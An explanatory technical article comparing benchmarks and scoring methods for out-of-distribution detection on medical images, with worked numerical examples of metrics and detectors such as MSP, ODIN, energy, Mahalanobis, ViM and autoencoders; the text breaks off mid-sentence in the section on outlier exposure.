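# Comparative benchmarks of out-of-distribution detectors on medical images

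## What does a benchmark of out-of-distribution detectors measure?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that scores how much each image given to a medical imaging model differs from the model's training images. Images from the same kind of data as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different kind are out-of-distribution (OOD). A hospital can use the score to decide when to withhold the model's answer and pass the image to a person. A benchmark runs several detectors on the same mixture of ID and OOD images and measures how well each detector's scores separate the two groups. Most of the detectors came from research on everyday photographs. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) wrote that no systematic comparison on medical images existed yet, and set one up in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*.

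Suppose a chest X-ray classifier receives three unusual films. The first shows a knee. The second shows a chest but comes from a scanner that the hospital bought after training ended. The third shows a disease that none of the training films showed.

A knee X-ray could plausibly reach a chest X-ray classifier by mistake. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) point out in *A knee cannot have lung disease* that hospital staff still link images to patients partly by hand, and that labels can get mixed up when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. If the department uses the classifier to decide which films a radiologist reads first, a knee film with a confident false finding can be read before the film of a patient with a collapsed lung. When the researchers fed non-chest images to CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, without a detector, it rejected none of them.

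The classifier may well label the scanner film correctly, but it can't do so for the film showing the new disease, which is otherwise ordinary but fits none of the available labels.

### Why the classifier still answers

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Many classifiers convert the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. These probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier of chest diseases that is given a knee film still divides all the probability among those diseases.

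A patient can have several lung diseases at once, so CheXnet passes each logit separately through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and all 14 outputs can in principle be low. But in the original design 14 low outputs mean a healthy chest, so even the network's best possible response to a knee X-ray would be read as a healthy chest. Wollek and colleagues added a fifteenth output for "no finding" to distinguish the two cases. Training doesn't teach the network to give low outputs for other kinds of image, because every training image is a chest X-ray and nothing penalises high outputs on anything else.

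Geometry also helps explain why a network can be confident on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, in each. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually stays inside a single unbounded region. From there, the logits change in proportion to distance, the gap between the largest and the rest generally keeps growing, and softmax drives the top probability towards one. The result applies only loosely to X-rays. Pixel values have a maximum, so confidence on real images cannot become arbitrarily high, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution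 Detection* (2021) notes.

A classifier can assign its answer a higher probability on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of three medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it answered "grasper", its mean probability was 79% on in-distribution frames and 94% on frames of robotic surgery on pigs.

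The classifier's probability can still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that the top softmax probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence. But they also found that it ranked ID images above OOD images more often than chance would. A detector needs only a useful ranking, and the benchmarks mostly measure ranking.

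### The parts of a benchmark

In the first evaluation by Cao and colleagues, for example, the ID training set consists of frontal chest X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health collection, with labels for 10 of its 14 findings. The ID test set consists of other X-rays of the same kind. The OOD test sets come in three groups: unrelated images, such as photographs, handwritten digits and X-rays of limbs; chest X-rays with the wrong view or from children; and chest X-rays showing the four findings that the researchers held back.

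The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each test image $x$ and flags the image as out-of-distribution when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar image. A metric then summarises how the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images compare.

Many detectors also have settings to tune, which requires a validation set with some OOD images. A benchmark can easily overstate the detectors' performance if researchers tune them on one half of a dataset and test them on the other. Cao and colleagues split their unrelated images into 14 groups, drew three at random for tuning and tested on the rest. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, recommends the same separation because a hospital cannot list in advance the strange images it will receive.

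### Kinds of shift, and the dispute over them

The scanner film is a case of covariate shift, because the image looks different but the labels still apply. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write this as a change in the distribution of images, $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$, while the relation between image and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The film with the new disease is near-OOD, because it is close to the training data but has unfamiliar content. The knee film is far-OOD, a category for images from another medical field, organ or type of scene. OpenMIBOOD has datasets for each category.

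| ID images and task | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue slides: recognise dividing cells | Other slide scanners | Other cancer types, from people and dogs | Cervical and breast cell samples in other stains |
| Gallbladder surgery video: name the instrument | Smoke in the picture | Different instruments, including robotic ones used on pigs | Bowel polyps; cataract surgery |
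| T1-weighted brain MRI: Alzheimer's disease or normal | T2-weighted MRI; a scanner model held out of training | Strokes; brain tumours; CT scans from the same collection | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

How much a far-OOD image should differ from the training images is debatable. Gutbrod and colleagues object that evaluations on natural images, which Cao and colleagues included, have limited relevance in medicine, and Wollek and colleagues agree that such images do not turn up in a radiology department's image pipeline. But *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other unsuitable images that can enter software for fundus images, which show the back of the eye. These include photographs of the outside of the eye, slit-lamp views and chest X-rays.

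The larger dispute is over how to categorise shifts. The general framework for everyday photographs recognises covariate shift, where the images change but the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, where a new class appears. Hong and colleagues argue that these two categories fit medicine badly. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes lung opacity from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays of normal contrast. A washed-out X-ray and a chest CT slice, both from patients with lung opacity, would each count as a covariate shift because the label still applies. Yet the classifier has a fair chance of labelling the X-ray correctly, while the CT slice is the wrong kind of input for it.

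Their alternative sorts seven things that can change into three kinds of shift. A new imaging modality or body area is a contextual shift, and a new disease or other target of the task is a semantic shift. Covariate shift covers changes in the imaging view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol with its preprocessing, and the group of patients. The knee film is therefore a contextual shift, and the new disease a semantic one. They recommend that a system reject images with a contextual shift outright, because any prediction on them is meaningless. They add that a physician can label images with a semantic shift for later retraining, and that covariates should vary within the training set so that the classifier learns to handle them.

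Gutbrod and colleagues grant that the new scheme is more precise, but they kept the older labels because, they argue, the new scheme does not account for some semantic shifts, such as a change of species, and two of their benchmarks contain images from dogs or pigs. (The nearest of the seven factors is the group of patients, which would classify a dog's tumour with a child's chest X-ray.) Their one change to the older scheme is to count an image from a different context as near-OOD, even if its label technically still applies, when the difference is large enough that one would expect the classifier to become unreliable. This is why brain CT is in the near-OOD column of the table and T2-weighted MRI is in the covariate column. The rule is practical, but careful people could disagree about how to apply it because it depends on predicting how a classifier will behave.

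Later papers disagree about what counts as near-OOD and far-OOD. *MARVEL* (2026) trains on tissue slides in the standard stain and classes slides with immunohistochemical staining, which marks particular proteins, as near-OOD. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) classes a set of immunohistochemistry slides as "very-far OOD", further out than slides of brain, uterine and skin cancers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) equates far-OOD with covariate shift, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps OpenMIBOOD's near and far sets and adds an "extreme-OOD" category. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the split for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, follows how hard the images are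 to detect rather than how similar they are in meaning, which makes it partly circular. Two "near-OOD" results may therefore not be comparable, and a reader has to check which images each one covers.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Some think that a good classifier should cope with every change of appearance, and that detectors should flag only new content. A version of OpenOOD, the main benchmark for everyday photographs, follows this view and merges covariate-shifted images with the ID set. OpenMIBOOD keeps the two separate and tests whether detectors can distinguish them. Flagging the scanner film therefore counts as an error in that version of OpenOOD but as correct in OpenMIBOOD.

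Anthony and colleagues defend the second view for medicine. They argue that a change of appearance can hide or distort the detail a diagnosis depends on, and that the classifier may then be right only by luck. They concede that covariate shifts range from harmless to ruinous, with no agreed boundary. Hong and colleagues likewise think a model should tolerate slight noise or a left-to-right flip. Both positions seem right for some images, which is a good reason to report covariate shift separately rather than average it with the rest.

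### Detecting misfits for a classifier, and detecting anomalies

The detectors discussed so far screen inputs for a classifier that performs a separate task. In a second line of work, researchers use no classifier and instead train a model only on normal scans, then use it to find anything that differs from them, including disease. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis (MOOD) challenge takes this approach.

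Zimmerer, Full and colleagues (2022) treat "out-of-distribution detection" and "anomaly detection" as interchangeable in *MOOD 2020*, the report on the MOOD challenge's first edition. Hong and colleagues distinguish the search for disease, which they consider a diagnostic task in itself, from OOD detection, which they say supports some other task. They exclude studies of disease detection from their survey, even when those studies call it OOD detection.

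An out-of-distribution detector and an anomaly detector may need to give opposite answers for the same image. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) attached an out-of-distribution detector to a network that looks for emphysema, a lung disease. That detector should not flag a chest X-ray showing emphysema, because the image is in-distribution (ID). An anomaly detector trained on healthy chests should flag it.

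"Normal" means whatever the training scans contain. The MOOD organisers supplied 800 brain MRI scans of healthy adults aged 22 to 35, and 550 abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or over who were due for a screening colonoscopy. Some of the people in the CT scans may have had bowel polyps, so the organisers did not count polyps as anomalies. Entrants had to return one score per scan (sample-level) in one task and one score per point in the scan (pixel-level) in the other.

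Cao, Wollek, Gutbrod, Anthony and their colleagues all test detectors that protect a classifier. The algorithm alone is not enough to identify which problem a study addresses. Cao and colleagues and some MOOD entrants both used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's training images, including diseased ones, while the MOOD entrants trained theirs on normal scans.

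Hong and colleagues also distinguish OOD detection from uncertainty measurement. An image that could show either of two diseases from the training data should make the classifier uncertain, but it is still ID. A detector that uses the classifier's uncertainty as its score will flag such images, and an OOD benchmark will count each flag as a false alarm.

### AUROC, average precision and FPR@95

In an example with eight test images, the four ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the four OOD images score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The detector separates the two groups fairly well, but the ID image at 0.6 scores higher than two of the OOD images.

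AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. The four OOD images and four ID images form 16 pairs. The OOD images that scored 0.7 and 0.9 each outscore all four ID images, and those that scored 0.4 and 0.5 each outscore three. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD images tend to score lower than ID images. Çallı and colleagues tested their detector on 21,176 ordinary chest X-rays and 14,821 X-rays of the wrong orientation or anatomy. They reported an AUROC of 0.99, which means that the OOD X-ray scored higher in about 99% of the roughly 314 million possible pairs.

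Average precision (AP) is computed from precision and recall at each point in the list of images, going from the highest score down. Precision is the share of images so far that are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD images found so far.

| Rank | Score | Image | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | OOD | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | OOD | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | ID | 2/4 | 2/3 |
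| 4 | 0.5 | OOD | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | OOD | 4/4 | 4/5 |

The formula weights each precision $P_n$ by the rise in recall at that step:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.8875.$$

The ID image at rank 3 adds nothing to AP, because recall does not rise there, but it lowers the precision at the two OOD images below it. Chance level for AP equals the share of OOD images in the test set, here one half, so an AP means little without that share. AP also depends on which group the detector is meant to find. Searching the same list for ID images, starting from the lowest score, gives an AP of 0.917. Gutbrod and colleagues compute both versions and combine them. Zimmerer and colleagues made AP the main metric of the MOOD challenge, partly because they considered it more robust than AUROC when one group outnumbers the other.

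FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, comes closest to measuring what a clinic needs to know, which is how many ordinary images the detector will flag if it has to catch 95% of the OOD ones. With only four OOD images, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. The detector then also flags one of the four ID images, the one that scored 0.6, so FPR@95 is 0.25. Zimmerer and colleagues describe the extremes in terms of a doctor's workload. At 0, the detector finds 95% of the anomalies without sending the doctor any normal scans, while at 1 the doctor has to inspect every scan and the detector saves no time. Some studies, including OpenMIBOOD, set the threshold on the ID images instead, which gives 0.5 for the same eight scores.

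AUROC and AP depend only on the order of the scores. If the top score drops from 0.9 to 0.71 but is still the highest, neither metric changes. This makes it possible to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, but a hospital still has to choose a score threshold for flagging images, and it cannot get one from a high AUROC.

The three metrics also don't depend on whether the classifier's answer was right. A film from the new scanner counts as OOD, just as the knee does, even if the classifier reads it correctly. Hong and colleagues describe one study that tested indirectly whether the uncertainty score picks out images the classifier is likely to misread. The researchers kept only the images with the lowest uncertainty, varied the proportion they kept, and measured the classifier's performance on those images. If the score does pick out the likely errors, performance should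 rise as they keep fewer images.

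## How do the main kinds of detector compute a score?

A classifier processes an image in stages, and a detector can compute its score from the output of any stage. The layers before the last one turn the image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer turns the features into logits, $z = W^\top h(x) + b$, where the matrix $W$ has one column of weights per class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Confidence-based detectors use the logits or the probabilities, feature-based detectors use $h(x)$, and hybrid detectors use both. Reconstruction-based detectors use a separate network instead of the classifier. A higher score $s(x)$ means a more unusual image.

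### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the classifier's chosen answer:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k .$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the classifier's top probability as the score, assuming that the classifier is less confident on OOD images. But softmax exaggerates small differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a top probability of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Some detectors built on vision-language models use a score similar to MSP, described in *In or Out?* (2023), which applies softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names.

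ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. Its inventors, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide the logits by a temperature $T$ and nudge the image before scoring it:

$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T).$$

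Raising the temperature $T$ reduces the effect of a close runner-up on the score. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 12 for dog, 11 for cat and 1 for truck, while an odd image has logits of 12, 7 and 7. At $T=1$ the top probability is 0.73 for the dog and 0.99 for the odd image, so the odd image wrongly scores higher. At $T=1000$ the dog scores slightly higher, with 0.33467 against 0.33445. At high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 5 for the odd image. Liang and colleagues observed that this average gap tends to be larger for ID images. With two classes there is only one gap, so temperature alone cannot change the order of the images.

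The nudge moves every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the top probability. For small $\varepsilon$, the log-probability rises by about $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k\rVert_1$, so images with steeper gradients gain more. ODIN works if ID images have the steeper gradients, as Liang and colleagues found on everyday photographs. This may not hold for a new classifier or type of image, and the approximation becomes unreliable when $\varepsilon$ is large.

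The nudge can also push nearly every top probability close to one. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saw this on chest X-rays and used a temperature of 5 to spread the scores out again. The wider spread makes a threshold easier to choose even when AUROC stays the same.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN by trying ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, which a hospital could not reproduce. The paper replaces the search with one that needs no OOD images.

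The energy score uses the logits directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T},$$

usually with $T=1$. It is close to minus the largest logit, so large logits mean low energy and a familiar image. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. The pairs (2, −2) and (12, 8) both give a top probability of 0.982, but their energies are −2.02 and −12.02. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier of everyday objects, in which an ID photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

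Liu and colleagues explain the difference between the maximum softmax probability and the energy score with the identity $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$. On ID images the energy tends to be lower and the top logit higher, so adding them cancels some of the signal. They also argue that energy follows the probability density of the training images, because training pushes down the energy of the correct class. This link is loose, because raising every logit for an image by the same amount lowers the energy by that amount without changing the usual training loss. The score therefore relies on the assumption that training happened to give ID images large logits. It fails when an OOD image strongly activates features of a trained class, and it can also fail on images far from the training data, where a ReLU network's logits may keep growing.

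Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles average several predictions. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at test time, passing the same image through the network $N$ times and averaging the outputs:

$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_k^{(n)}(x), \qquad s(x) = -\max_k \bar{p}_k(x).$$

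If half the passes give one disease a probability of 0.99 and the other half give 0.99 to a second disease, the average for each is about 0.5, even though every pass was confident. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which combines the predictions of many plausible networks instead of relying on one.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks from scratch, five by default, and averages their probabilities. The networks differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training images. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one.

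Both methods rely on the predictions agreeing on familiar images, where the training labels constrain them, and diverging elsewhere. The methods fail when the networks make the same mistake, which is plausible because they all learned from the same data. Like any uncertainty score, the average also flags ambiguous ID images, and Hong and colleagues add that a poorly fitted model can cause the same false alarms.

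OpenMIBOOD's version of dropout switches off channels only in the last feature layer and averages the logits before applying softmax. The logits are a linear function of those features, so their average over many passes approaches the ordinary logits, apart from a scale factor, and the resulting score should be close to plain MSP.

### What the logits leave out

A simple example is a classifier with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes, whose logits are $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The training images have mean features of (2, 0) in one class and (−2, 0) in the other. Within each class, the variance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$. A typical image has features (2, 0.1), while an odd image has features (2, 1), five standard deviations from the class mean along $x_2$.

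Both images have logits of 2 and −2, and so a top probability of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} = 0.982 .$$

Their energies are also equal, at −2.02. The classifier had no use for $x_2$, because it does not help to separate the classes, so the last layer gave it a weight of zero. No score computed from these logits alone can tell the two images apart. (ODIN could do so in a real network, because its gradient passes back through the earlier layers.)

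*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, two images have the same energy if the difference between their feature vectors lies in the null space of the last layer, the set of directions that leave every logit unchanged. Such directions exist whenever there are more features than classes, which is nearly always the case. OpenMIBOOD's classifier of dividing cells is a ResNet50, a standard network with 2,048 final features. It has three classes, so at least 2,045 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on its logits.

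*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily while confining the change in the features to the null space. The altered images looked like none of the training images, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose adding a linear layer that compresses the features before the last layer and a training penalty that makes the logits respond more strongly to small changes. But the added layer has its own null space, so any improvement has to come from the retraining, which may lead the earlier layers to produce more useful features.

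### Distances between features

A feature-based detector can use $x_2$. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, first compute the mean feature vector of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

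$$\hat{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(h(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \big(h(x)-\hat{\mu}_c\big)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat{\mu}_c\big).$$

In the example, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class is $(x_1-2)^2/1 + x_2^2/0.04$. The typical image scores $0.1^2/0.04 = 0.25$, and the odd one scores $1^2/0.04 = 25$. An ordinary image at (3, 0) is as far from the class mean in a straight line as the odd image, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 because the covariance matrix accounts for the class's larger variance along $x_1$.

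The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such clouds would lead to a classifier of exactly the softmax form. This does not show that a softmax classifier must have Gaussian features, and they claim only that it "might". They found that assigning images to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as softmax, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes as support for the assumption. But accuracy mostly tests the region between the classes, while an OOD detector depends on the outer edges of the clouds, where a Gaussian may fit badly.

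A class with two separate clusters breaks the assumption, because its mean may lie in the empty space between them. A class that varies much more than the others also breaks it, because the shared covariance makes its ordinary images look unusual. Small datasets also make the covariance hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but OpenMIBOOD's tumour benchmark has only 2,328 ID image crops across training, validation and testing.

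A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. In the example, with equally common classes, that Gaussian has a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.04. The typical image ($0.25 - 1.05$) and the odd image ($25 - 25.8$) then both score $-0.8$. The subtraction cancels every direction in which the classes do not differ. This helps when those directions contain only noise, but here it removes the only sign that the image is odd.

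The k-nearest-neighbours detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. As Gutbrod and colleagues describe it, the detector scales every feature vector to length one, $u(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert .$$

The nearest-neighbour method needs enough training images near every legitimate case. A patient with a rare form of a trained disease may have few neighbours and score as OOD. The scaling also discards the length of the vector, which can matter. In the example, (0.5, 0.25) is an ordinary member of the class centred on (2, 0), but points in the same direction as the odd image at (2, 1), so the two coincide after scaling. An accidental match like this is much less likely with thousands of features.

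The features do not even have to come from a neural network: some detectors use a histogram of the image's pixel intensities.

### The residual score and ViM

Feature vectors from ID images usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in the rest. The residual score measures how much of a new vector lies in the directions of little variation. Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of the feature space so that the bias $b$ drops out of the logits. They then compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where each row of $X$ is the shifted feature vector of one training image. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal space. If the columns of $R$ are the remaining eigenvectors and $h$ is the shifted feature vector, then

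$$s_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert R R^{\top} h \rVert .$$

With $D=1$ in the example, the principal space is the $x_1$ axis and the residual is the size of $x_2$, which is 0.1 for the typical image and 1 for the odd one. The score relies on ID features lying close to a flat, low-dimensional space and OOD features straying from it. It ignores the classes, and any image whose features lie inside the principal space scores zero, however far they are from the training data.

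Wang and colleagues combine the residual with the logits in a detector called ViM, short for virtual-logit matching. They treat "out-of-distribution" as an additional class and give it a logit of its own, $z_0 = \alpha\, s_{\text{res}}(x)$. The constant $\alpha$ is the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The score is the softmax probability of the additional class:

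$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

Ranking images by ViM's probability is the same as ranking them by $\alpha\, s_{\text{res}}(x) + E(x)$, the scaled residual plus the energy score with $T=1$. If the two classes in the example are equally common and Gaussian, $\alpha$ is about 12.6. The table adds two more images, one halfway between the classes and one far out along $x_1$.

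| Features | Top probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1), typical | 0.982 | −2.02 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| (2, 1), odd | 0.982 | −2.02 | 25 | 1 | 0.99998 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 0.5 | −0.69 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (20, 0), far out | 1.000 | −20 | 324 | 0 | 0.000000002 |

The image at (0, 0) has the lowest possible top probability, so MSP flags it. Its Mahalanobis distance is unremarkable, since more than one in ten ID images lie further from their nearest class mean. The image at (20, 0) is nothing like the training data, but only the Mahalanobis distance detects this. Its large logits give it high confidence and low energy, and its residual is zero. ViM combines the energy and the residual, so it scores this image as the most familiar of the four.

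Other hybrid detectors edit the features and then compute the energy. For example, ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes small ones. Both rely on the assumption that abnormal activations cause the high confidence on OOD images, so neither helps when the activations look normal.

### When an OOD image lands inside a class

Now suppose an image of something new also has features (2, 0.1). Every score in the table is then the same as for the typical image. No calculation on these features can distinguish the two images, because computing the features removed whatever differed between them.

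This seems to happen with real medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues plotted the features of their surgical-instrument classifier with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map. Most of the frames from robotic surgery on pigs fell near the "grasper" class, which was also the classifier's high-confidence answer. Berger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and on their map the X-rays of patients with fractures overlapped substantially with the two trained classes. t-SNE distorts distances, so these maps suggest an overlap without proving it. An overlap would be easy to explain, because training does not push the network to represent features, such as a broken rib, that do not help to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung.

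One response is to look at earlier layers, which keep more detail about edges, colours and textures. In the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues average each layer's features over the positions in the image, compute class means and a shared covariance for that layer, and measure the squared distance $d_\ell^2(x)$ to the nearest class. They also nudge the image as ODIN does, this time in the direction that reduces the distance. The final score is a weighted sum over the layers:

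$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell^2(x).$$

A logistic regression on validation images sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$, so unhelpful layers get a weight near zero. This assumes that future OOD images will differ from ID images in the same layers as the OOD images in the validation set did. Weights learned from blurred images may work poorly for detecting a new disease. Early layers also respond to changes in appearance that don't affect the diagnosis, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag those changes.

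Gram matrices capture a different type of information from the same layers. Each channel of a layer produces a map of how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. If $F_{ip}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$, the Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp} .$$

If two channels with four positions each both have the values (1, 1, 0, 0), then $G_{12} = 2$. If the second channel has (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, then $G_{12} = 0$, although the average of each channel is unchanged. A detector that averages over positions misses this difference. The Gram detector stores the lowest and highest value of every entry across the training images of each class. For a new image, it adds up how far the entries fall outside their ranges for the predicted class, over all layers. The method relies on unfamiliar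 images containing unusual combinations of patterns. One strange training image can widen the ranges and hide later anomalies, while a small training set makes the ranges too narrow. An OOD image made of ordinary textures in the wrong arrangement may stay within every range.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction-based detector does not depend on what a classifier has kept. An autoencoder rebuilds each image from a short code, giving $\hat{x}$. Its training minimises the error on ID images, and the same error then serves as the score:

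$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Each term scores one pixel, so the detector can also show where the anomaly is. Berger and colleagues think this is probably why the approach is so popular in medical imaging. The drawback is that a separate model can react to changes that don't affect the classifier, whereas a detector inside the classifier would not.

An autoencoder may accurately rebuild images unlike those it was trained on, although the method assumes that it will not. The two-feature example shows why, if we treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as pixels. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code does best by storing $x_1$. It rebuilds the odd image (2, 1) as (2, 0), for an error of 1, but it copies (20, 0) exactly. Its error is the residual score, apart from the square, so it also misses images that are unusual only in $x_1$. With a two-number code, the autoencoder can copy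 any input perfectly, and the error on the odd image falls to zero.

Real autoencoders are nonlinear, but the difficulty is similar. A network with a large code may learn general rules for copying edges and textures, which also work on a tumour. A smaller code prevents this but blurs the fine detail of healthy tissue, which raises the error on normal scans. This blur can add more to a scan's average error than a lesion does. Suppose a lesion fills one thousandth of a scan and has a squared error of 0.25 at each point. It adds 0.00025 to the average error, while a slight blur with a squared error of 0.001 everywhere adds four times as much. A lesion with nearly the same brightness as the surrounding tissue also gives a small error, even if the network replaces it with healthy tissue.

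Diffusion models offer another way to rebuild an image. In training, the network learns to remove random noise from ID images. To score a new image, the detector adds noise $\epsilon$ up to a chosen level $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from one towards zero as the noise increases. It then has the network remove the noise and compares the result with the original. The noise should destroy the anomaly, and the network should fill the gap with normal tissue. With too little noise, the anomaly survives and appears in the reconstruction. With too much, the network invents a different healthy anatomy, and every scan gets a large error. Small and large anomalies may need different noise levels, and the detector has to choose one before it knows what it is looking for.

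### Outlier exposure

All the detectors so far can in principle learn from ID images alone, although several need OOD images to tune their settings. Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training itself. In its basic form, the classifier learns to answer correctly on ID images and to spread its probability evenly over the $K$ classes on the outliers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big].$$

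The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. Training on outliers such as (2, 1) would push the example classifier's logits to depend on $x_2$, and MSP could then detect the odd image.

Liu and colleagues use energy instead. They replace the second term with penalties on ID images whose energy exceeds a limit $m_{\text{in}}$ and on outliers whose energy falls below a limit $m_{\text{out}}$:

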